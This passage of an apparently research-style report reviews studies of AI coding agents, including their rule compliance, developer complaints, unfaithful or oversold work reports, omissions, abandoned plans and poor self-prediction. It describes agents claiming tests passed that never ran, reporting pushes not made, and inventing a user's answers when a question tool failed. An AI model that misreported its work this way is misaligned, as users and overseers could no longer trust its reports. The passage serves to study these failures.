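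Even the most consistent model usually followed more than one sequence of steps, but the count of sequences does not show how often it followed each. Ten runs count as two sequences whether they split nine to one or five to five. Llama's runs first diverged at the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

### Steady and wrong

Mehta's study also found that varied procedures tended to go with wrong answers. Accuracy ranged across models from 82% to 87% on questions where the model used one or two distinct sequences, and from 41% to 65% where it used four or more. But hard questions can cause both the variation and the errors. The link weakened when Mehta controlled for difficulty, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it disappeared.

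An agent can also work in nearly the same way every time and still get a question wrong. Mehta classed 36 questions as hard because the models averaged less than 40% on them. In 61 cases, a model used at most two sequences in its ten attempts at one of these questions, and the scoring marked 52 of the 61 as wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", which leaves about 36 that were actually wrong.

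Mehta had selected these questions for low scores, so the high proportion is not surprising and does not estimate how often a steady agent is wrong in general. It does show that an agent can be steady and still be wrong. It also helps to explain why taking the most common answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better. Three of the four models were then right on 87% to 88% of the questions they answered, but they left between 38% and 46% of the questions unanswered.

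The same problem would affect a test of working habits. An agent that never tested the invoices in ten runs of the migration could score perfectly for consistency, while one that tested them in nine of the ten would score lower despite doing much better work.

### Following a rule from one commit to the next

A context file gives every session of a project the same instructions, so researchers can check whether agents follow a rule each time it applies. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) draws on 621 versions of such files from public software projects. It also uses 6,541 commits, or saved sets of changes to a project's files, that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made while those versions were in force.

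There were far too many rules to check by hand, so the researchers had a language model extract each one and describe what a commit that obeyed it would look like. For example, if a rule required method names to be in "camelCase", every method name that the commit added or changed would have to fit that pattern. Another model then wrote ten short scripts to test whether a commit obeyed the rule, along with ten pairs of invented commits, one obeying the rule and one breaking it. The researchers kept a script only if it judged at least two pairs correctly and largely agreed with another script. They then ran it on the real commits that touched a relevant type of file and calculated the share that complied.

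They could evaluate 2,053 instructions this way. Compliance averaged 59.8%, but that average combines 54.4% of instructions that agents followed in every relevant commit, 37.3% that they followed in none, and only 8.3% that they followed in some. If this pattern is real, a manager who has seen agents follow a rule several times can reasonably expect them to follow it again, but she has learned little about whether they will follow the other rules in the file.

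Some of the pattern is due to thin evidence. Half the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and the 26.3% with only one could only have a rate of 0% or 100%. Several commits may also come from a single session. However, among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

Faulty scripts are a more serious problem, because a script makes the same mistake every time. When one of the researchers checked 94 of them, only 67 tested the rule correctly. The most common error was to treat an example in the context file as the rule itself, such as by requiring one particular filename. Such a script tends to fail every commit, so agents appear never to follow the rule. Many other scripts passed a commit unless they found a violation, which can make agents appear always to follow the rule. Voria and colleagues point out that these errors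 push the average in opposite directions. The errors could also make the split between "always" and "never" look sharper than it is, and checking more commits would not correct this.

Even a correct script doesn't show that the context file caused an agent to follow a rule. The scripts examined whole files, so an agent could gain or lose credit for code that somebody else had written. Agents may also have followed some rules because they would have worked that way anyway, much as Devstral-small did when a standard plan matched its habits.

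### What a commit cannot show

The study did not cover most of what this report calls working practice, because Voria and colleagues tried to exclude instructions whose effects they could not see in a commit. They give the example of "run the linter". A linter is a program that checks code for likely errors and poor style, and an agent that runs it and finds nothing to fix can deliver exactly the same files as an agent that never runs it. Instructions about building and running the software made up 8.8% of the clear, practical instructions in the files, but only 2.9% of those the researchers classed as visible in a commit.

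For the same reason, the manager would find it hard to check whether the system had followed her rule that no table counts as done until its test passes. She could tell from the session log that the invoice test was missing, but not from the finished files.

The 59.8% average therefore mostly measures the form of the code, and half of the evaluated instructions concerned implementation details. Agents complied with those 63.6% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% for testing instructions that left a visible trace. This was the only difference between categories that held up when the researchers required more commits per instruction. It suggests that the overall average may overstate how well agents follow instructions about working habits, though a rule about how to write tests is quite different from a rule about when to run them.

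### When a different system reads the same rules

Compliance averaged 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Voria and colleagues warn teams not to assume that a context file will work as well after they switch agents. The advice is sensible, but the averages come from different projects with different rules, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to the agent.

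Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, made a cleaner comparison by giving the same 278-word rules file to four agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Each had to extend small web applications in three steps. Two of the rules unintentionally conflicted on these tasks. One was to build exactly what each task asked for. The other was to require a key identifying the request for any operation a caller might retry, such as a payment, so that the application could recognise a repeat and not charge the customer twice.

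Three agents kept to the task, but Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, added the key requirement to operations where the task had not asked for it. Dhuri's hidden tests never sent a key, so Codex CLI passed 67.7% of them with the file, down from 99.0% without it. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

Codex CLI's choice was defensible, because the rules also told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The tests reflect Dhuri's own reading of the conflict, so the lower score does not mean that Codex CLI disregarded the file. The experiment also does not show that this is a stable habit, since the score fell in only six of the twelve applications and Dhuri scored just one run for each combination of agent, application and file.

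Dhuri also looked for signs that the rules lost influence between the first step and the third, but the result was inconclusive. The measure relied on automatic checks for coding faults, and all 31 faults the checks flagged in the finished code were false alarms.

Still, the conflict shows how replacing a model could change a project's working practice without anyone editing the rules. A team may not notice that two instructions conflict if its current model always resolves the conflict the same way, and the next model may resolve it differently. Anthropic's engineers saw a milder effect when the context resets they had added for Sonnet 4.5 proved useless for Opus 4.5. A direct test would change the model while keeping the project, rules and harness fixed. Neither Dhuri nor Voria and colleagues did this.

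### What developers complain about

Logs from real projects show more than commits do, because they include what the developer and the agent wrote to each other. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of the same name, with almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that records each session and links it to the resulting commits. They are early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

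In the logged Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in 50.2% of turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. But pushback includes any correction, rejection or report of a failure, so it does not always mean the agent departed from a procedure.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the objections more closely. It combined an earlier, smaller release of SWE-chat with logs that developers had published through another tool, SpecStory, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes in which the developer had corrected the agent or complained. A second pass rejected nearly half of these episodes as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

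The table shows the seven categories of problem. An episode can belong to more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Problem | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.3% | The developer wanted a minimal database change, and the agent built a full migration workflow |
| Misreading the developer's intent | 27.0% | The developer wanted separate pages, and the agent built endless scrolling |
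| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | The agent declared a feature complete, and it failed when the developer used it |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | The agent added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosing a technical problem | 11.6% | The agent blamed old settings for errors in the current code |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% | The developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format |
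| Running a command incorrectly | 2.9% | The agent used a command separator that the developer's system did not accept |

In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was extra effort or reduced trust for the developer. These figures leave out anything the developer didn't mention, so a session in which an agent skipped a test and nobody noticed counts as free of problems.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell significantly. Better models are a likely reason, but some of the fall may come from a shift to the command line. Command-line sessions had fewer problems per message than sessions inside a code editor (0.051 compared with 0.132), and they became more common in the later months. Tang and colleagues checked the trend in each category separately for the two settings, but they give the trend in the overall rate only for both together.

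As the overall rate of problems fell, broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a larger share of those that remained, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a smaller share. The share of broken constraints rose significantly in both settings. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but not significantly in either, so the evidence for that change is weaker. A problem's share can grow even as the problem becomes less frequent. Broken constraints, for example, may have declined, but more slowly than faulty code.

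### The agent, the repository or the user?

Problems also tended to recur. The probability of a problem in a session was 0.519 if the previous session in the same repository (the store of a project's files and their history) had at least one problem, and 0.336 if it had none.

Lasting differences between repositories could produce the same figures even if one bad session does not lead to another. Suppose that half of all repositories have a problem in 62% of their sessions and the other half in 20%, with the same number of sessions in each and no effect of one session on the next. About 76% of the sessions with a problem then come from the first half, so the probability of a problem in the next session is 0.76 × 0.62 + 0.24 × 0.20, or about 0.52. After a session without a problem, the same calculation gives about 0.34. Tang and colleagues found almost exactly these probabilities.

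The lasting difference could come from the user. The study counts only problems that a developer objected to, so a demanding developer will have problems in session after session with an agent that someone else would find satisfactory. A developer who prefers long sessions also gives the agent more chances to go wrong in each one.

The cause could also lie in the repository or the computer. Incorrectly run commands had by far the strongest tendency to recur. Among neighbouring sessions that both had problems, this error was about four times as likely as usual in the second session if it had occurred in the first. This fits a local cause, because a new session starts on the same computer and has no record that the command failed unless the agent or the developer left a note. For faulty code, the figure was 1.6 times. An earlier session may have left a fault that the next one built on, as happened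 to the agents in *FeatureArc*.

The agent's own habits are a third possibility, since many teams probably use the same agent for session after session. Tang and colleagues could not isolate the agent's effect by comparing models, because the SpecStory logs don't record which model was running and Claude models wrote 94.9% of the annotated responses in the SWE-chat data.

The existing logs could still help narrow down the cause. If problems carry over from one session to the next, neighbouring sessions in a repository should resemble each other more than sessions months apart. If the cause is a lasting trait of the user, the repository or the agent, the time between sessions should matter much less. Researchers could then check whether developers who work in several repositories have the same problems in each. Isolating the agent's effect would probably require an experiment, since developers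 who switch agents mid-project often do so because something has gone wrong.

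## Do reports of finished work match what was done?

More than a fifth of the complaints that Tang and colleagues collected were about how an agent described its own work. These include only the faults that developers noticed. To find the rest, researchers have to compare agents' reports with logs. Three groups did this in 2026 using SWE-chat, a set of sessions that Baumann and colleagues published. One group found false or unsupported claims in 37% of reports and another found severe cases in 1.8% of sessions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

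### Claims that agents took back

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, started with 1,221 episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and found the original reports. They kept a case if the user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted the fault or corrected it.

A model may back down just because the user pushes, so an admission alone is weak evidence, and Yang and colleagues also needed the log. They call a claim *unfaithful* if the agent's records contradict it or if it goes further than they support. They could identify what was wrong with 339 claims, but for another 56 the records did not show the state of the work clearly enough.

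The table gives their four categories. A few claims belong to more than one, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Problem | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but the search page still asked for 100 |
| Misreporting an observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported that pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14, when it had added four and there were ten |
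| Giving a faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent said that a tool printed no closing message in trial runs, and the user produced a trial run with the message |
| Crediting evidence to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported a fix as deployed and healthy, but the health check had covered the previous version |

Most of the agents that overstated their success had done real work. One merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done". But it had pushed to the project's main repository instead of a contributor's copy, so the user's request was still unfinished. Another agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it plugs into, where it started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung at the next attempt. To make the report honest, the agent only had to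 add that it had not yet tried the plugin in the real program.

Like the agent that wrote the flush patch for Django, these agents had a real result but concluded more from it than it supported.

The 69.3% figure covers only claims that users caught and agents conceded, and some faults are easier to catch than others. A user who starts a plugin will notice that it hangs, but may never learn that the agent misidentified the cause. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of the ones that were caught and conceded.

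After a user objected, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raise both averages, and the medians are three turns and 5.6 minutes. The recorded time covers the agent's replies and commands, not the user's reading or thinking. It also includes time spent finishing work that would have remained even if the agent had reported its progress honestly.

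Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was surely with software that didn't work, and a truthful report would not have prevented it.

These figures don't include the effects of claims that nobody challenged. In the to-do example, the wrong total was already in a file that describes the state of the project when the user happened to ask how six items had become 14. If he hadn't asked, the error could have stayed in the file for later sessions.

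### How often a report contains an unfaithful claim

To measure this without relying on complaints, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. They removed messages that were not about completed work and a few they could not classify, which left 435 reports. One author compared each report with the log up to that point, and another verified the labels. They faulted an agent only if it claimed something that the records contradicted or did not establish, so leaving out a test was not enough by itself.

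By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

A report usually makes several claims, so the share of claims that are unfaithful is lower than the share of reports that contain one. Yang and colleagues don't state the share of claims, but they tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and its published error rates imply that about 480 of those claims, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful. Most claims were therefore faithful, but a reader who accepted a whole report would often have accepted at least one unfaithful claim.

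Yang and colleagues warn that the 37.24% figure applies to their sample and is not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They took only one report from each session, even if there were several, and may have missed claims in the reports they read. Verification by the second author is also a weaker check than independent labelling.

### What a report leaves out

An agent can mislead a reader without writing a single false sentence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work appears in its final message at all. They used 5,115 SWE-chat sessions that had both a final message and a log of tool calls. A language model split each message into separate claims. Matching rules, with a model's help in unclear cases, then linked each claim to at most one action in the log. The score is:

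omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to / all logged actions)

Omission averaged 0.906. The agents' final messages referred to 9.4% of what they had done, or about one action in eleven.

This overstates how much the reports leave out, because each claim can be matched to only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A report with four claims about 59 actions can therefore match at most four of them, about 7%, however candid the agent is. If an agent writes that it updated all twelve settings files, it gets credit for one edit and the other eleven count as omitted.

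Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that some omission is inevitable, because a report that covered every action would be as long as the log and users would have no reason to read it instead. They also found that omission was similarly common whether or not the developer kept the agent's code. It was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the code.

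An omission is misleading when the missing fact would change what the reader does next. The manager of the database migration needs to know that the agent never tested the invoices, especially if it tells her the migration is complete, but she doesn't need to know which files it opened. A failed test or a change that the agent later undid could matter just as much as the untested invoices.

The omission score can't pick these out because it gives every action the same weight. Leaving out a failed test counts the same as leaving out a file search. A better measure would count only the actions that bear on the reader's decision, but someone would have to judge which those are.

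Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to check whether the claims were true. The model that helped with the matching marked 35.3% of claims as unsupported by the log. When the researchers checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with it little more often than chance would predict. The model had accepted 67% of those claims, while the researchers accepted 36%. They rightly draw no conclusion from the 35.3%, and it doesn't corroborate the similar figure of 37% that Yang and colleagues found.

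### When the agent has left its own plan

In the same study, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how often agents drop their own stated plans, which the experiments on prescribed steps could not show. They found a stated plan in 2,646 sessions, and agents left an average of 27.7% of the planned steps undone.

The measurement is coarse because it sorts every planned step and every logged action into only six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. A planned test of the invoices could count as carried out because the agent ran some other command, which would make the 27.7% figure too low. But the model that extracted the plans also added steps that were not in the agent's text, 33 of the 171 checked by hand. The agent was unlikely to carry these out, which would make the figure too high. Users may also have changed their minds partway through a session. The figure suggests that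 agents often depart from their plans, but the exact number is uncertain.

Developers were no more likely to alter the agent's code later when the agent had left its plan. The estimated odds ratio was 1.00 (95% interval 0.74 to 1.35), where 1 means no difference. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that some departures from their four-phase plan were good judgement.

The reports written after such departures are more troubling. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of actions that each report implied with the plan and with the log:

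repair = share of the report's sequence that fits the plan − share that fits the log

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, then stops, but reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported actions fit the plan, in the right order, but only the edit fits the log. Repair is the share that fits the plan minus the share that fits the log, which is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. If the agent had run the tests, both shares would be 1 and repair would be zero.

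Median repair across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But repair rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report drifts back towards the plan.

Some of that correlation results from how repair is calculated. Repair can be positive only when the agent has departed from the plan, because if the agent carries out the whole plan in order, any sequence that fits the plan must also fit the log. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that does not remove this effect. Pairing each plan and log with a report from another session would show how much of the correlation appears even when the report is unrelated to the work.

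Individual cases are harder to explain away. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but every command it ran had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes, but the log contains no push. Both agents reported the usual last step of a job without having done it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that the agents may well have "believed" their reports, and nothing in the logs they studied shows an intention to deceive.

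### Overselling in whole sessions

The 1.8% figure comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce, 2026), a study of about 8,600 real sessions. Transluce, a research organisation, took some of the sessions from SWE-chat and the rest from its own work. The study measured *overselling*, among other behaviours. An agent oversells if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the log supports, when the agent could easily have given an accurate account.

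Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions with a written rubric. It had to collect the agent's claims about the work, look for the evidence behind each one, and decide whether the user would form a false impression. A caveat excused the agent only if it identified the specific gap. An agent that had not checked a page was excused if it said it could not open the page in a browser, but "Let me know if you hit issues" did not excuse a test it never ran. A claim still counted if the agent corrected it later.

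The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and classed it as severe in 1.8% of all sessions.

A case counted as severe if a false report had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or if the conduct was flagrant, as when an agent invented a result or its written reasoning showed that it knew its claim was false. Honest misreadings of a real result did not count as severe. For every case that Opus 5 classed as severe, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong and then decide whether the verdict should stand.

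In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions and save the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer all sixteen times. The agent wrote down a specific choice each time anyway and saved the list as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

The rubric also counts a much milder case as ordinary overselling, though a borderline one. An agent added a link to a website's menu and listed it under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had good reason to think the link was there, and the user could check at a glance.

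In 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, the same judge found overselling in only 5.7% and severe overselling in 0.1%. Differences in the models, the tasks or the way people gave instructions could all contribute to the gap between 5.7% and the 34.7% found in SWE-chat. The gap is a good reason not to quote any figure from SWE-chat as the rate at which AI agents oversell their work.

Within SWE-chat, the rate ranged from 62.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 17.4% for Opus 4.7. This difference is weak evidence of progress, because the two figures come from 37 and 46 sessions and people chose different models for different work. The Transluce researchers call comparisons between models unreliable.

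### Why 37% and 1.8% can both be right

The figures measure different things:

| Source | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | SWE-chat sessions with any overselling | 34.7% |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |

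Comparing the 37.2% with the overall rate of overselling mostly resolves the apparent contradiction, because the 1.8% is a small part of the 34.7%.

The two large figures are within three points of each other partly by luck, because they measure different things. Yang and colleagues read one report from each session and counted any unfaithful claim, including a wrong total or a mistaken explanation. The Transluce judge read every message in a session, which raises the rate by giving the agent more chances to fail. But it counted only claims that would have misled the user about something that mattered, which lowers the rate. Both figures also draw on SWE-chat, so any peculiarity of its early adopters would affect both.

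Yang and colleagues would count the migration agent's report as unfaithful because of its false claim about the invoices, and the Transluce judge would count the session as overselling. The judge would class it as severe only with further evidence, such as a log entry showing that the firm had started to use the new database because of the report, or reasoning in which the agent noted that the test was missing.

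The rubric calls for the milder rating when severity is in doubt, so some serious cases were probably rated as milder. The Transluce researchers also found it hard to catch agents that misled users by omission, because that required checking the entire session for what was missing. The larger figures are more useful to a manager deciding how carefully to read a report. The 1.8% is closer to the rate, in one population of users, of incidents that would alarm her and that the log is enough to prove.

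### When an agent admits that it has failed

If completion claims are often unreliable, it would help to know whether admissions of failure are more reliable. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested five models on building, extending or improving another agent for a customer. For the building and improving jobs, they compared each final report with the log, the delivered files and the feedback the model received during development.

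Of the model's 61 reports, 40 described the work as complete, and the records contradicted nine of these. The other 21 described the work as only partly done or failed, and the records contradicted none of them.

In four of the nine, the model said its code worked without having run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output for both sample cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 said that its web-research agent was validated and that all the agent's citations led to real sources. One round earlier, it had been told that both sample cases scored 5 out of 100 and that no matching citations were found.

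This pattern makes sense because a model that reports a fault has at least found it, while one that wrongly claims success has usually missed or ignored a fault. But with only 21 reports, finding no contradictions is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. Reports that admit a fault also tend to claim less, so there is less for the records to contradict.

The other 31 completion reports were not necessarily right. Wang and colleagues counted a report as unsupported only if it conflicted with the model's own records, so later failures did not count. A model could accurately report that its agent had passed the sample cases and still give the customer an agent that did not work. On new cases, the agents that the models had built from scratch scored an average of 11.2 out of 100, and 20 of the 50 scored zero.

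## How well can a model predict its own working habits?

A work report describes a finished job, so a manager can check it against the log. Before handing over a job, though, the manager needs to know how the agent will work, and the easiest way to find out is to ask it. An agent asked about a database migration might answer that it would test every table before calling the migration complete. That answer may reflect some knowledge of how this particular model behaves, but it may also be what almost any model would answer, because people who write about good programmers and good AI assistants describe them as testing their work.

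One answer can't show which it is. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed a large experiment to separate the two. They collected *self-predictions*, a model's forecasts of how it will behave, and scored them against its actual behaviour.

### Asking a model how often it gives in

The study covers nine tests of behaviour and twelve model configurations. Six configurations are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning.

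One of the nine tests measures sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user who is wrong. The model answers a multiple-choice exam question, and the user then insists on a different option. For each exam subject, the researchers calculated how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

They then asked the model to forecast that rate. In the simplest version, the model read a description of the situation and predicted how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. In a better-informed version, it saw the exam questions and the user's objections and made a forecast for each case.

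The score is the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates across subjects. Suppose a model gives in 10%, 30% and 50% of the time in three subjects. Forecasts of 40%, 60% and 80% have a perfect correlation of 1, although each is 30 points too high, because they rise in step with the real rates. A model that forecasts 0% for all three scores zero because it has not ranked the subjects.

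Llama 3.3 70B did just that when it had only the description. When it saw the exact questions, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.20 with its behaviour. This need not reflect self-knowledge. Many models give in on some subjects, so a forecaster can score well above zero without knowing anything about Llama in particular. The average rate at which the other models gave in on each subject, which ignores Llama's answers, had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's behaviour.

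Blandfort and Pawar therefore repeated the questions with "capable AI agents in general" in place of "you". They also scored each model's forecasts about itself against the behaviour of every other model. If those forecasts draw on information specific to the model, they should match its own behaviour best, and its answers about AI agents in general should match that behaviour less well.

### Whose behaviour do the answers describe?

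The table shows the average correlation with the tested model's behaviour across all the models and tests the researchers could score.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself, with a record of its behaviour in other conditions | +0.19 |
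| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model, with the same record | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself, with the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, with the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' forecasts about themselves, with the exact test items | +0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The model's forecasts improved when it had more information, but not when it was asked about itself instead of AI agents in general. When it was shown the exact items, its forecasts about AI agents in general did at least as well as its forecasts about "you" (the difference was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.10).

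The 0.35 in the table means that the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Averaging cancels out some individual errors, so this could happen even if each model's own answers predicted its behaviour slightly better than any other single model's answers did. A fairer test takes one model's forecasts at a time. These had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models, so a model's description of itself fits other models almost as well.

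The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 has a similar weakness, because Sonnet 4 may be better at extrapolating from a record. To deal with this, the researchers had the six smaller models read one another's records. On average, a model predicted its own behaviour from its own record no better than it predicted another model's from that model's record (0.24 and 0.25).

These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing particular to each model for it to know. The researchers estimated how much there was:

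model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach, given measurement noise. If *r* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 0.69. It was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because most models do badly on the same subjects. It was about 0.97 for obeying a company's policy, so a model with self-knowledge would have had plenty of room to show it on that test.

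The forecasts may still contain a little information specific to the model itself. After the researchers adjusted for the average behaviour of the other models, forecasts made with the exact items had a correlation of 0.12 with a model's behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). They note that the correlation could also come from something in the items that the other models' behaviour doesn't reflect.

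Blandfort and Pawar wrote down thirteen expected outcomes before scoring the final test data. Nine held, one held in part and three failed. The nine included the central one, that removing the model from the question does not make predictions less accurate.

### A favourable tilt

Naming the model did change the forecasts in one respect, by making them more favourable to the model. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, forecasts from a description were on average 15 percentage points lower when the question was about "you" than when it was about AI agents in general. With the exact items, they were 9 points lower. The difference was in the same direction on all six tests. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the forecast. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

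A lower forecast is sometimes more accurate. In the test of reward hacking, the model takes an exam that shows the marks for each option, and an option it believes to be wrong carries the most marks. Forecasts made from a description were on average 2 points too low when the question was about "you" and 31 points too high when it was about AI agents in general. Across all nine tests, the typical error was about the same size for both questions, at 25 points for "you" and 27 for AI agents in general. Asking about AI agents in general removes much of the bias, but it doesn't make the typical forecast more accurate.

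The wording of the replies suggests where the tilt comes from. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, a model tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", when asked about itself, but estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. Of the answers about "you", 72% were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was about AI agents in general.

A manager who asks an agent "Do you test your work before you finish?" wants a prediction of what it will do, but she may well get a stated procedure instead. The answer can correctly describe what the agent should do and still give her no information about how often the agent does it.

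### Larger models and trained models

Blandfort and Pawar's results don't settle whether more capable models predict their own habits better. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the three larger models' self-reports from a description scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. That rules out a dramatic improvement but not a useful one. Across all twelve entries, the more capable ones tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could easily be chance.

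Where larger models were better at predicting their own working habits, their predictions about AI agents in general improved about as much. The larger models seem to have become better at reading the test items and predicting how assistants respond to them.

The researchers also tried to teach four models to predict their own behaviour. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards answering "yes" in many categories of question, trained it on its own measured rates, and asked it to predict its leaning in 40 categories they had held back. The correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's forecasts and its behaviour rose from 0.46 before training to 0.93 afterwards. All four models improved.

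But the training also changed how the models behaved. The description and the behaviour come from the same parameters, so adjusting one can shift the other. Llama's leaning moved the most, by 0.27 on average, while Gemma 4 31B's moved by only 0.05. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model trained in this way partly describes how it behaved before the training. Their figures show this for Qwen2.5 72B, whose forecasts after training fitted its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). They name Llama as their example, but its forecasts fitted its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74). Either way, developers would have to measure the behaviour again after training before they could trust the description.

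Training on these rates improved self-reports on the demographic bias test for all four models, but it brought no consistent gain on sycophancy or exam accuracy. Part of the gain on bias remained after the researchers accounted for the models having become more typical.

### How close does this come to working habits?

The nine tests cover demographic bias, exam accuracy, sycophancy, reward hacking, misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure, harmful conduct in staged corporate scenarios, and two kinds of behaviour in airline customer service. None of them measures whether a model keeps notes, splits a task into steps or checks its output, so applying the results to working habits is extrapolation.

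The two airline tests come closest because, as with a manager's context file, the model has to follow written rules over many steps despite pressure to break them. Both tests use τ²-bench, the simulated customer service in which an agent cancelled Sophia's flights. The model has a written policy of about 1,300 words and can edit a reservation database, and a simulated customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids. One test measures how often the model makes the forbidden change, and the other measures how often it hands the customer to a human colleague.

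On these two tests, the general pattern reversed. When the model could see the opening situation, its forecasts about "you" had a correlation of 0.11 with rule-breaking, while its forecasts about AI agents in general had a correlation of −0.09. For handing over to a human, the figures were 0.22 and 0.02. This could reflect some of the self-knowledge that was missing elsewhere. But each correlation rests on only seven conditions, and the two tests are not independent because they score the same recorded conversations. Other models' forecasts about themselves also did about as well or better, at 0.24 and 0.21.

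These tests would make it hard for a model to show that it knew its own tendencies. The model saw only the opening of a conversation that could run to 40 steps, so it might have forecast poorly because it didn't know what the customer would do next. An agent forecasting how it will carry out a three-session migration has the same difficulty.

When predicting from a description, the models also unexpectedly understated how often they would hand a customer to a human, by 38 percentage points on average. Handing over is often the right response when a customer demands something forbidden, so the error can't be explained simply as hiding bad behaviour.

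It would be fairly easy to test directly whether a model can predict its own working habits. The four models in Liu and colleagues' study differed a great deal in how often they reproduced a fault before patching it, so each had its own rate to predict. Researchers could ask each model how often it does this on several kinds of problem, ask the same question about AI agents in general, and compare both sets of answers with the logs.

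### Forecasts of cost and success

Two studies of programming agents tested forecasts that are closer to real work, though neither tested forecasts about procedure. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents predict, before starting a repair, how many tokens it would take. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and customers usually pay by the token. Although the agents could explore the project first, their forecasts correlated with the real totals at 0.39 at most, and every model underestimated.

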